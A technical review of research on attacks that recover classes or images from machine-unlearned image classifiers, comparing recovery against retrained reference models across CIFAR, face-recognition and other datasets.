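Ha and colleagues also ran the attack on a face-recognition network, because privacy requests are more likely to concern people than CIFAR classes such as frogs and lorries. They trained the network on CASIA-WebFace, a set of photographs labelled by identity, and then unlearned 500 people. With five photographs of each person, the attack raised accuracy on those people to 25.47% for DELETE and 78.90% for the retrained reference.

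The second number is more striking because it measures the face-service problem that Cai and colleagues described. Anyone with the retrained network's weights and five photographs of each person could still recognize those 500 people in almost four out of five pictures, and retained accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points.

DELETE's excess is −53 points, but again the network was worse than the reference. Its accuracy on the people it should have kept had already fallen from 99.16% in the original to 86.83% before the attack.

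Ha and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph most affected the prediction. After the attack on the DELETE model, the maps concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth again. The researchers take this to mean that a little adaptation restores the cues to the forgotten identity. They may be right, but the maps are weak evidence that the network retained information about that person, because a face-recognition network relies on eyes, noses and mouths for everyone, including people whose faces were never in its training data.

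### The rerun

Dehghani and colleagues reran the prototype attack as a baseline for their own attack, also with five real images and a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, their retrained references recovered 10.5% on average, compared with 58.7% in Ha and colleagues' results. DELETE recovered 75.9%, not far below its earlier figure, so its excess over the retrained references grew from 25 points to about 65.

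Ha and colleagues measured accuracy on the forget class's training images, while Dehghani and colleagues used test images. Using test images could well lower the result for DELETE, whose feature extractor had trained on the first set, but should hardly affect the reference, which had trained on neither.

The choice of class doesn't explain the gap either. Dehghani and colleagues trained a separate reference for each of the ten classes, and recovery ranged from 2.9% for cars to 17.8% for birds, far below 58.7%.

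That leaves $\alpha$ and the networks themselves as possible explanations. In the sweep above, the reference fell from 27% at $\alpha = 0.8$ to 2% at 0.6, so a value of about 0.7 would give roughly 10%. But the same value would put DELETE between 29% and 71%, and the rerun found 76%. The one-point limit doesn't seem to have held in the rerun, because DELETE lost more than a point of retained test accuracy on all ten classes and over five points on one of them. Differences in training could also matter, because they affect the lengths of the head's rows, and so how a new row of length 1 compares with them, even in two networks with the same test accuracy. The gap remains unexplained, but attacking both teams' networks at the same $\alpha$, with the new row scaled to match the others, would probably show its cause.

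Despite the low figure, the retrained features contain information about the missing class. Dehghani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the features of the same ten references, using real labelled images, and it recognized between 69% and 86% of the test images of that class. The probe had far more than five examples to learn from, and it could find the direction that best separates the class, whereas the prototype attack always uses the average.

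The same comparison shows that the attack can miss a class that is still present in an unlearned model's features. For SCRUB it recovered only 1.4% on average, while a linear probe identified the class from the same features with 85% to 96% accuracy. Retained accuracy stayed at 94.3% after the attack, which suggests that the new row almost never had the highest score on any image, as one would expect if it were too short or too diluted by the old row. Judged by the prototype attack alone, SCRUB would have appeared to remove the class almost completely.

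On CIFAR-100, the rerun reversed some conclusions. With ten classes unlearned at once, DELETE recovered 44.7% and the reference 10.6%. That is an excess of +34 points, compared with −13 in the original experiment. SalUn's excess went from −33 to +33. The rerun's SalUn model had 79% test accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 17% in the original. Ha and colleagues seem to have run SalUn without any retained data, which would explain the original model's low accuracy. These figures describe particular trained models rather than fixed properties of SalUn or DELETE.

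The reference result varies just as much with the type of network. On CIFAR-10, Dehghani and colleagues recovered 65.9% from retrained ViT-B/16 references and 2.2% from retrained Swin-T references, although both are transformers. Pretraining is a likely reason. The original ViT-B/16 had 98% test accuracy, which is very hard to reach by training such a network on CIFAR-10 alone, while the original Swin-T had only 83%. Ha and colleagues tested two smaller transformers with about 71% test accuracy, and recovered 14% and 27% from the retrained versions. If the ViT-B/16 references started from pretrained weights, they may have learned about the "missing" class before the experiment began.

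### A recovered class or a new one

Dehghani and colleagues object that an attacker with labelled examples may build a new region for the class in feature space even if the unlearned model kept little of the old one. The method's history supports this objection, because researchers developed prototypical networks to recognize classes that a network had never trained on. When the same calculation works on an unlearned model, the natural first guess is that the attacker has taught the model the class as if it were new.

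Five images don't contain enough information to define "cat" from scratch, so the new row's success must come mostly from the feature extractor. But the attack can't show how much of this the extractor learned from cats and how much is general ability it learned from other animals.

A decisive control would compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that differs only in never having trained on the class. Both should have the same architecture and the same starting weights, and those weights shouldn't come from a dataset that includes the class. The attacker should use the same five images on both models and score both on the same test images. Since $\alpha$ affects the two models differently, it would be best to compare whole curves of forget accuracy against the loss of retained accuracy. The comparison should also cover many classes and many draws of the five images. If the unlearned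 model's curve is clearly higher, the difference comes from its earlier training on the class.

Dehghani and colleagues come fairly close to this on CIFAR-10, with a matched reference for each class. DELETE's excess was between 50 and 82 points for all ten classes. Part of this may be because the attack pushed DELETE harder, since DELETE lost more retained accuracy than the references did, but it's difficult to see how that could account for 50 points. The objection therefore doesn't hold for this model, and most of what the attack recovered was probably there already. The objection does apply to the raw results. Random Label's 64% in the original experiment, for example, is only five points above a network that had never trained on the class, and with one class per run and three runs, that difference could easily be chance.

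A damaged model needs a further control, because comparing it with an undamaged reference is unfair. One could give both networks five images of something neither had trained on, such as tulips for a CIFAR-10 network. If the damaged model learns tulips as poorly as it relearns cats, its low score on cats reflects general damage. If it learns tulips about as well as the reference does but still can't relearn cats, the unlearning has affected cats specifically.

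Someone who doesn't want a company to recognize them has little reason to care about this objection, since five photographs are enough to restore recognition either way. But the objection is very important when judging whether the unlearning method worked, so Dehghani and colleagues designed an attack that uses no real images.

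## Recovery without any forgotten examples

Two teams tested attacks that use nothing from the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retained data alone. Dehghani and colleagues fed only random vectors to the head, without using any images. Both teams recovered forgotten behaviour, but the retained-data result is much easier to interpret.

### Fine-tuning on retained data

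Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then unlearned 500 individual images, 1% of the training set. In one version all 500 were airplanes, a tenth of that class, and in another they came from all ten classes. The attacker has the unlearned model's weights and the other 49,500 images, and continues training the model on those images for ten epochs at a low learning rate.

When the researchers chose the 500 forget images at random, or chose very typical ones, the reference model, retrained from random weights, already labelled nearly all of them correctly. That left almost nothing for an attack to recover. They therefore chose the images whose labels were least predictable from the rest of the data, according to published estimates. The reference model labelled slightly less than half of these atypical airplanes correctly.

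The tests covered about ten unlearning methods. Some, such as SCRUB and Random Label, change what the model outputs for forget images. Others shrink, delete or penalize weights. Circuit Breakers, which comes from work on language models, pushes the inner-layer features of forget images away from those the original model gave them.

SCRUB, Random Label and Circuit Breakers all reduced accuracy on the atypical airplanes to roughly the reference's level. Fine-tuning on retained data then raised it to almost 100%, but did not change the reference's accuracy. Circuit Breakers changes the model's features, yet the forgotten labels still came back, so a change in the features does not establish that the information was deleted.

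Every correct answer here is "airplane", so a model that overpredicts that label would also score well. This happened in a separate test that rounded the models' weights to fewer and fewer bits, which can restore knowledge in unlearned language models. Forget accuracy didn't change until about eight bits, when the networks collapsed and most of them scored 100% on the forget set because they labeled every image "airplane". The version of the fine-tuning attack with images from all ten classes rules out this explanation for that attack, since the model needs the right label for each image. Many unlearned models again reached nearly 100% there, while the reference stayed very low.

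It is less clear why the attack works. Most unlearning methods move the weights only a short way, and the models that stayed closest to the original weights recovered most. Training on the retained images probably leads the network back toward its original solution, which fitted the forgotten images too. Consistent with this, a network unlearned with SCRUB recovered less when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained images with CIFAR-10 test images, which the network had never trained on.

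The results for a method called Catastrophic Forgetting are odd at first sight, because this method itself consists of training on retained data. It adds a strong weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero. The attack uses the same images without the decay:

| Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
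| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |

This was one of the more resistant of the existing methods, and even after a hundred epochs it gave back 24 points.

A standard privacy check would not have detected the problem. A simple membership inference attack scored 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference, where chance is 50%.

The researchers ran each setting only once, reasoning that the differences were already large. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and with a bigger network, but the effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. There SCRUB rose from 86% to 93% while the reference fell from 68% to 64%, but SCRUB had not forgotten much to begin with. The attacker also needs nearly the whole original training set, which the company has but an outsider usually doesn't. Still, the gap on CIFAR-10 was about 50 points,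 with no forgotten images in the fine-tuning data and a reference that didn't change. That is very hard to explain unless the unlearned networks had kept something about those particular images.

### Why a whole class is different

The airplane experiment does not show that retained data can bring back a whole class, because 4,500 other airplanes stayed in the retained data and training continued to reward the label "airplane". When a whole class is removed, nothing in the retained data rewards its label, and fine-tuning tends to suppress it further.

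To unlearn a class, Gao and colleagues took a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on the other nine. Accuracy on the omitted class fell to 48% on average but varied widely between runs. When they fine-tuned only the head, it fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.2%, about one percentage point lower than after fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning only the head left the features intact, as Hiding does, so changing the head alone may also be enough to restore the class.

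### The source-free audit

The attack by Dehghani and colleagues, which they call the Source-Free Relearning Audit, changes only the head. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose head takes 512 numbers as input, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw random vectors of 512 numbers from a standard normal distribution and feed them to the head.
2. Continue until the head has assigned 500,000 vectors to each of the nine retained classes.
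3. From each class, keep the 500 vectors with the highest confidence, along with their labels.
4. From each class, also keep the 500 vectors with the lowest confidence, and relabel them as the forget class.
5. Train the head on these 9,000 vectors while the feature extractor stays frozen.

Generating the vectors takes about a second on a graphics card. During training, the researchers use a held-out validation set to select the best version of the head. If that set consists of synthetic vectors, the attack needs no data, but if it contains real images, the choice of when to stop training uses information this attacker wouldn't have.

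The random vectors don't resemble real features. About half the numbers in a random vector are negative, but this network's real features are never negative, because its last step before the head sets negative values to zero. Dehghani and colleagues regard the low-confidence vectors as points near the boundaries between classes, and use them to test whether the head can form a new region there that captures real forget images. They don't claim that these vectors look like the forget class.

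The table gives CIFAR-10 results averaged over ten runs, each with a different forget class. "Excess gain" is the rise in forget accuracy minus the reference's rise. Finetune means fine-tuning on retained data, and Negative Gradient+ is Negative Gradient with additional training on retained data.

| Model | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Excess gain (points) | Retained accuracy lost (points) |
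|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 32.7% | – | 2.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | +62 | 4.2 |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | +62 | 4.2 |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | +40 | 4.7 |
| Random Label | 12.8% | 71.6% | +26 | 0.9 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.0% | 70.5% | +25 | 0.9 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 8.7% | 58.9% | +17 | 1.0 |
| Negative Gradient | 7.5% | 56.8% | +17 | 0.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0 | 3.3 |
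| Finetune | 0.0% | 32.0% | −1 | 1.5 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | −10 | 2.2 |

For DELETE and Bad Teacher, random numbers and a few thousand arbitrary labels recovered more of the class than five real photographs did in the prototype attack. With the same inputs and labels, networks that had never trained on the class also classified a third of it correctly, so the raw figure for SCRUB is not evidence that the network retained anything about the class.

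Low recovery doesn't prove erasure either. Linear probes on the features of the Finetune models recognized the missing class with 87% to 95% accuracy, compared with 69% to 86% for the references, yet the audit didn't distinguish them. The outcome can also depend on details of the attack. For dogs in the SCRUB model, ranking the random vectors by a different measure of uncertainty reduced recovery from moderate to none. For horses in the Bad Teacher model, making every number in the random vectors positive, without changing their lengths, reduced recovery from 98.6% to 0.1%.

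The results also differ between datasets and networks. SCRUB showed no clear excess on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it reached 75%, 28 points above the reference's 47%. DELETE's excess on CIFAR-10 was 79 points with a ViT-B/16 but only 10 with a Swin-T.

### What one training step does

Dehghani and colleagues give a mathematical argument, their Proposition 1, for why such vectors can help. Take an image of the forget class $c$ with features $z$, and compare its score for $c$ with its score for a retained class $j$. Leaving out the biases, the margin is

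$$m_j(z) = (w_c - w_j)\cdot z.$$

One training step on a synthetic vector $s$ with the label $c$ moves the row $w_c$ toward $s$ and the row $w_j$ away from it. The size of the combined movement depends on the probabilities $q$ that the model gives to the two classes:

$$\alpha_j(s) = 1 - q_c(s) + q_j(s)$$

This is close to 1 for most of the vectors. Averaged over the synthetic vectors and over real forget images, the margin therefore changes by

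$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta m_j] = \eta\,(\mu_S \cdot \mu_E + r_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu_S$ is the average of the relabelled vectors, $\mu_E$ is the average of the real forget-class features, and $r_j$ is the error from treating $\alpha_j$ as exactly 1. The margin grows on average whenever the bracket is positive, and

$$\mu_S \cdot \mu_E > |r_j|$$

is enough to guarantee this. In words, the synthetic vectors don't have to look like the forgotten class. Their average only has to point in roughly the same direction as the average of the real features, by enough to outweigh the error.

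The proposition covers only one step, but the audit takes many. It also leaves out the synthetic vectors for the retained classes, which the head trains on at the same time. A margin can grow and still be negative, in which case the image keeps its wrong label. The attacker can't check the condition in advance, because $\mu_E$ comes from real images, and the attack may succeed even if the condition fails.

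Dehghani and colleagues measured the alignment $\mu_S \cdot \mu_E$ afterwards and found that it predicted recovery poorly. For Bad Teacher, it was slightly negative for all ten classes, yet these models recovered almost completely. For SCRUB with cars as the forget class, it was strongly positive, at 1.44, but the recovery was among SCRUB's weakest.

The missing biases may explain part of this. The audit trains them along with the rows, and by the same algebra they add $\eta$ times the average of $\alpha_j$ to the margin. For the Bad Teacher model that had forgotten horses, the researchers measured an average $\alpha_j$ of 1.013 and an alignment of −0.08, so in a plain gradient step the biases would raise the margin by about $1.01\eta$ and the rows would lower it by about $0.08\eta$. The audit uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales the steps, so the real proportions will differ. A larger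 bias raises the "horse" score by the same amount on every image.

### A class for everything unfamiliar

If the score of the forget class rises on every image, the model predicts that class wherever no other class scores highly. The head may then be using it as a "none of the above" label. Bad Teacher's forget images fit this explanation well, because before the attack the model assigned them to retained classes with an average confidence of 26%, compared with 96% for retained images that it classified correctly. In a ten-class dataset, an image that belongs to none of the nine retained classes must belong to the forgotten one. Forget accuracy therefore can't show whether the model recognizes horses or only recognizes that an image belongs to none of the other nine classes.

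In another experiment, Dehghani and colleagues replaced the forget class's row in the head with random numbers and ran the audit again. In the Bad Teacher model, recovery for horses was 98.8% with the random row and 98.7% with the old row, and the two DELETE figures were just as close. With a random row, the attacker's procedure would be the same whichever class was missing, so the head can learn only a region that the nine retained classes leave free. The forgotten images happen to fall into that region.

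Part of the 62-point excess could be a mark left by the unlearning itself, rather than a remnant of what the network originally learned about horses. Bad Teacher trains the model to copy an untrained network on forget images, which makes its outputs for them unusually uncertain. A model that never saw a horse has had no such training and will often be fairly sure that a horse is a deer. The excess does show that the features separate the forgotten images from the rest. Dehghani and colleagues claim little more than that, and say explicitly that it doesn't establish memorization of the training images. To test whether the excess reflects surviving knowledge of horses, one could show the attacked model photographs of tulips. If it calls them horses, the attack has taught it to use that label for unfamiliar things.

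The experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues doesn't have this problem, at least in the version with images from all ten classes, because the unfamiliarity of an odd photograph doesn't indicate whether it shows a frog or a ship.

### The Relearning Score

An attacker could reach 100% forget accuracy by making the model call everything a horse. Dehghani and colleagues therefore combine two quantities, with all accuracies written as numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of retained accuracy that survives the attack, and the other is the gain in forget accuracy:

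$$R_r = 1 - \max(0,\ A_r^{\text{before}} - A_r^{\text{after}})$$

$$R_f = \max(0,\ A_f^{\text{after}} - A_f^{\text{before}})$$

The Relearning Score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

$$RS = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

The excess score, $\Delta RS$, is the unlearned model's score minus that of the reference for the same class.

Take the Negative Gradient+ model that had forgotten horses. The audit raised its accuracy on horses from 0.1% to 11.0%, so $R_f = 0.109$. If retained accuracy hadn't changed, the score would be

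$$RS = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.109}{1 + 0.109} \approx 0.20.$$

The paper's main text gives 0.11 for this case, but its detailed tables give 0.20, so the 0.11 seems to be a mistake. Retained accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.4%, but the score still rounds to 0.20.

That example also shows how little the score penalizes lost accuracy on the retained classes. On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the audit lowered the retrained references' retained accuracy by 7.6 points on average, and some models with several forgotten classes lost almost 8. With the references' average recovery of 47%, a loss of 7.6 points lowers the score only from 0.64 to 0.62. At those averages, a model labels 47 of the 100 forgotten test images correctly after the audit but mislabels about 750 more of the 9,900 retained ones. Few people would call that restoring a class, and Ha and colleagues allowed a loss of only one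 point in their prototype attack. Dehghani and colleagues do advise reading the score together with retained accuracy, and suggest deciding in advance how large a loss to accept.

The summary tables also report the highest score and the highest excess across the forget classes, because the audit is designed to find the worst case. This makes the excess look more general than it is. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, all ten methods have a positive maximum excess with ResNet-18. But averaged over the ten classes tested, the gain in forget accuracy is higher than the reference's only for Random Label and Bad Teacher. DELETE averages 34%, compared with 39% for the reference.

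### Several classes at once

The attacker can give every low-confidence vector the same label if only one class was forgotten, but must choose a label for each vector if there were several. Random vectors have no true class, so the audit chooses their labels using the unlearned head's output probabilities. It goes through the forgotten classes in numerical order and assigns each one the unassigned vectors with the highest probability for that class, however small. Lower-numbered classes are therefore assigned vectors first, so renumbering the classes could change the result.

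The audit's results are erratic. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 11% from DELETE with two forgotten classes, nothing with five and 16.5% with ten. The prototype attack recovered between 39% and 45% from the same three models, so the five-class model still held the information. Its retained accuracy didn't change at all during the audit, which suggests that the procedure kept the head it started with. Dehghani and colleagues call the multi-class version fragile and don't treat the differences between five and ten classes as a measure of how well a method forgets.

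Bad Teacher's results are more regular, and they support the "none of the above" reading. On CIFAR-100 the audit recovered 97% with one forgotten class, 61% with two, 28% with five and 14.5% with ten. The last three results aren't far above the 50%, 20% and 10% that an attack would get by identifying every forgotten image and then guessing its class. With SalUn, the audit recovered about 52% with both five and ten classes, far above guessing, so the model's head and features must still have contained information about the individual classes.

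It's harder to say how much of this recovery exceeds what a retrained network would give. On CIFAR-100, the audit recovered 0% from the retrained reference with two, five and ten forgotten classes, so the excess score equals the raw score. The reference's features were still of some use for the missing classes, because the prototype attack recovered part of them in all three cases.

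## Recovery from the model's outputs

An unlearned model may never label a picture "cat" and still give "cat" a slightly higher probability on pictures of cats than on pictures of ships. Anyone who can query the model for its probabilities can see this difference, so an attacker may be able to recover the class without the weights. But a higher probability for "cat" is weak evidence that the model retains the class unless the increase occurs mainly on pictures of cats.

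### A score below the threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input has 16 features, each present a tenth of the time, which the network compresses into four numbers, so features must share space. In the main experiment, they arranged two features, A and B, to push the four numbers in exactly opposite directions.

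The network computes a score for each feature and outputs the score if it is positive and zero if it isn't. For an input that contains only B, at strength $m$, the score for B is

$$z_B = q\,m + b,$$

where $b$ is a bias and $q$ is how strongly B raises its own score. For an input that contains only A, it is $-q\,m + b$.

Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to keep its output for B near zero, without changing the encoder, the part that compresses the input. In all 100 networks $q$ was still positive afterwards, so B still raised its own score. But the score now almost always stayed below zero, and the output was zero whether or not B was present. To undo this, they restored one number, $b$, to its value before the suppression.

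They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that the output is higher for a random input that contains B than for one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the output tends to be higher when B is absent. Restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. In a separate set of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before the suppression and 0.820 after the bias was restored, so restoring this one number recovered most of the original ability.

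That ability was limited to begin with. An input with A at strength 0.3 and no B produces the same hidden activations as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no output layer can tell them apart. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of the inputs without B, the restored networks detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

The old bias has to come from an earlier checkpoint, so Samanta and colleagues don't present this as a general attack. But changing the bias shifts every score by the same amount and keeps their order, so someone with the weights could raise the bias until every score is positive and then rank the inputs, without knowing its old value. This works only if the hidden numbers still contain B, and restoring the bias no longer helped when the researchers had also trained the encoder.

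### When a larger output is misleading

Samanta and colleagues also tried removing the minus sign, so that a score of −0.7 gives an output of 0.7. In a made-up example of what goes wrong, $q$ is 0.5, the suppressed bias is −1, the original bias is −0.1, and each feature has a strength of 0.6.

| Input | Suppressed score | Suppressed output | Output with absolute value | Output with old bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
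| Only B | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only A | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The absolute value raises the output for B more than the old bias does, but raises it even more when B is absent from the input. Its AUROC in the real networks was 0.159, so the output was usually higher for the input without B than for the input with B. In all 100 networks, every input with only A got a higher output for B than every input with only B.

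Testing only on inputs with B would not have revealed this. On those inputs, the average squared error fell almost equally with both methods, from 0.397 to 0.229 with the absolute value and to 0.223 with the old bias. On inputs without B, the error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.001 with the old bias. Recovery therefore requires the output to stay low on inputs without B, as well as to rise on inputs with B.

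A small output can also be informative. Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in networks with GELU, a smoother function that doesn't cut negative scores off at zero. The typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. Someone with only the outputs could have detected B about as well as before, without repairing the network. An image classifier's probabilities are similar, because softmax makes them small but never exactly zero.

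### The Membership Recall Attack

In *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) use these leftover probabilities to relabel forgotten images. For CIFAR-10, they unlearned half the training images in each of five classes (cars, cats, dogs, horses and lorries), 12,500 in all. The attacker has those images without their labels, mixed with the 10,000 test images, and tries to label all of them.

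The attack treats the unlearned model as a teacher that makes many mistakes, and trains a second network, the student, to correct them:

1. Blend random pairs of images, $\tilde{x} = \beta x_1 + (1-\beta)x_2$. The weight $\beta$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends are one image with a trace of another.
2. Ask the unlearned model for its probabilities on each blend, and train the student to match them. After the first epoch, the target is a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the student's own.
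3. Give both networks the original, unblended images. For each image and each class, multiply the two probabilities.
4. For each class, select the images with the highest products and train the student on them, with that class as the label.
5. If the attacker has the weights, train the unlearned model on images selected in the same way.
6. Repeat the whole cycle.

Most of the recovery comes from step 4, which selects the same number of images for each class, choosing those the unlearned model rates most likely to belong to it. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 4% on a cat picture and 0.1% on a ship. It labels neither picture "cat", but the cat picture ranks far above the ship when the attack selects images for that class. For a model unlearned with SalUn, a student that went through only the first two steps labelled 2.7% of the forgotten images correctly. Adding the selection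 step raised this to 61.5%.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. "Closed" means the attacker sees only outputs and ends up with the student, and "open" means the attacker also retrains the unlearned model. Influence unlearning estimates how much the forget set changed each weight and reverses the change. L1-sparse pushes many weights to zero while it unlearns. The original model had 83.3% test accuracy.

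| Method | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy, closed | Forget accuracy, open | Test accuracy before attack | Test accuracy, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 11.7% | 61.5% | 99.7% | 48.6% | 82.9% |
| UNSC | 3.1% | 51.3% | 92.1% | 19.3% | 77.4% |
| Boundary unlearning | 8.2% | 50.7% | 87.7% | 46.2% | 78.3% |
| Negative Gradient | 26.7% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 58.2% |
| Random Label | 15.3% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 47.1% |
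| L1-sparse | 15.4% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Fisher | 14.2% | 19.5% | 72.6% | 16.4% | 70.8% |
| Influence unlearning | 9.0% | 9.6% | 75.9% | 10.5% | 68.9% |

The last row is the most surprising. After influence unlearning, the model was hardly better than chance on ten classes, and the student learned almost nothing from it. But when the attacker could also train the unlearned model directly, its test accuracy rose to 68.9%. Some of Xu and colleagues' language models recovered in a similar way.

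The closed and open attacks also differ in how many images they select. On CIFAR-10, the closed attack selects 1,350 images per class in step 4, while the open attack selects about 113. The attacker has only 1,000 ship images, all from the test set, so at least 350 of the images that the closed attack selects as ships show something else. A smaller selection might have improved the closed attack's results. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where both attacks selected the same share of images, access to the weights still raised SalUn's forget accuracy from 71.2% to 94.8%.

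### What a retrained model would score

Sui and colleagues describe their results as a leak of private information, but they don't compare the unlearned models with a network retrained without the 12,500 removed images. This comparison matters because they removed only half of each class. A retrained network would still have 2,500 pictures of cars to learn from, and would recognize most of the forgotten cars without any attack.

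In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without half of one class, and it labelled 90.5% of the forgotten images correctly. Sui and colleagues used a less accurate network and removed half of five classes, so their retrained reference would score lower, perhaps near 80%.

By that standard, the unlearned models had forgotten far too much before the attack began, including whole classes that they were supposed to keep. Most had test accuracy close to or below about 42%, which is what a model would have if it lost five classes completely and kept the other five intact.

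The closed attack's 61.5% for SalUn is therefore probably lower than a retrained network would reach by simply looking at the images. It shows that the model's outputs still contained information about cars and cats, which the model was entitled to have from the retained half. It doesn't show that anything survived from the forgotten half. (In this dataset the attacker could also label the pictures by eye. The threat would be more serious with faces, where the label is a name.)

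The open attack is much better evidence. With SalUn, the recovered model labelled 99.7% of the forgotten images correctly but only 82.9% of the test images. The attacker trained on both sets in the same way, without labels for either, so accuracy on the two should have been similar if the weights had kept nothing about the forgotten images in particular. The forgotten images come from only five classes, which could be easier than average, but cats and dogs are usually among the hardest classes in CIFAR-10. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where the open attack on UNSC reached 98.5% on the forgotten images and 59.8% on the test images. Even the original model had only 64.3% test accuracy on that dataset, so a reference model retrained without the forgotten images could hardly label 98.5% of them correctly.

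The models unlearned with Random Label and L1-sparse on CIFAR-10 fail this check. Their accuracy on the forgotten images stayed below their test accuracy, so the recovery is not evidence that they retain information about particular images.

### Is precise forgetting easier to undo?

Sui and colleagues sum up their findings as "precise forgetting, easy recalling". They argue that a method that removes only what it should leaves the model good at everything else, so the model gives the student cleaner labels. In the closed attack on CIFAR-10, models unlearned with SalUn and UNSC, which they consider precise, gained 50 and 48 points. The model unlearned with L1-sparse gained 8, and they attribute the smaller gain to the damage pruning does to the weights.

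The results don't support this idea well, though it is plausible. Before the attack, L1-sparse had nearly the same test accuracy as SalUn, and UNSC was far worse than either. Negative Gradient had the highest test accuracy and gained only 9 points. On CIFAR-100, Random Label gained the most in the closed attack, rising from 8.6% to 53.7%, while SalUn rose by 13 points. A method that starts from a lower forget accuracy also has more room to gain.

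For the open attack, the distance the weights have moved may be a better explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearned models closest to their original weights recovered most, and Sui and colleagues say that pruning makes the weights very different from the originals. One could test this by comparing the distance moved with the recovery across all eight methods, at the same starting forget accuracy.

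### Finding out which class is missing

The Source-Free Relearning Audit by Dehghani and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows which class the model has forgotten. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker with few or no images can identify that class. An attacker with example images from every class can easily identify it by looking for the class that the model never predicts.

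In the version that needs no images, the attacker starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximize the model's confidence in one class. The attacker repeats this several times for every class and keeps the best result for each. The final images still look like noise, but the model's confidence is usually very high for classes it has kept and lower for a class it has forgotten. The class with unusually low confidence is probably the forgotten one.

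An attacker who has the weights can compute which pixel changes raise the probability of the class. For an attacker without the weights, Zheng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random images, then repeatedly selects those with the highest probability for the class, combines them, and slightly alters the results. They tested both versions on four datasets of ten classes each and five unlearning methods, including retraining from scratch.

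When the model had forgotten one class, the white-box version correctly marked an average of 98.5% of the classes as forgotten or kept, and the black-box version 78%. Zheng and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing. But with one forgotten class out of ten, an attacker who marks every class as kept scores 90%, and one who marks a single random class as forgotten scores 82% on average. The white-box attack clearly works, while the black-box attack scores below both baselines.

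A third attack needs the weights and a small amount of data. The attacker freezes the feature extractor, trains many new heads on small sets of images, and compares their weights with those of the unlearned model's head. Heads trained on retained classes tend to be more similar to the unlearned model's head. A decision tree trained on the differences was right 91.6% of the time with one forgotten class and 96.1% with three. This attack remained effective as the number of forgotten classes grew, while the white-box noise attack failed abruptly with more than four.

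All of these attacks work about as well on retrained models. On those models, the white-box noise attack averaged between 99.75% and 100% across four datasets, depending on how the attacker picked out the unusual class. One of the retrained models is suspect, because the handwritten-digit network labelled 28% of the forgotten digits correctly, which a network that never trained on the digit shouldn't do. But the average is too high for the attack to have failed on the other three datasets. So identifying the missing class isn't evidence that the model retains any information about it. The head has ten outputs, training has used only nine, and the attack finds the unused one. Identifying the class is still a privacy problem if the class is a person, because it reveals who asked for deletion.

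Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's attack through similar classes trains a small classifier on the output for the retained class closest to the forgotten one. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) reports that a class-by-class attack of this kind, with cars as the forgotten class and lorries as the neighbour, had an accuracy of 90.1% on retrained CIFAR-10 networks, 9.7% on networks unlearned with SCRUB and 6.5% on those unlearned with SalUn. A likely reason is that a network which has never seen a car takes it for a lorry, and these unlearned networks often don't. They may still be able to tell cars from lorries, or unlearning may only have made their outputs for car images unnatural. Either way, anyone with a retrained model for comparison can distinguish the unlearned networks from it.

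### Small changes to forgotten images

An unlearned model may misclassify a forgotten photograph but recognize a slightly altered copy. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge when it happens more often than in a retrained model. They add a little random noise to a forgotten image $x$ with label $y$, many times over, and compute

$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one, $x'$ is the noisy image and $\tau$ is the size of the noise. If the unlearned model gets 90 of 100 noisy copies right and the retrained model gets 60, the ratio is 1.5. Anything above 1 counts as residual knowledge. The test needs no weights, but it does need the forgotten images and a retrained model.

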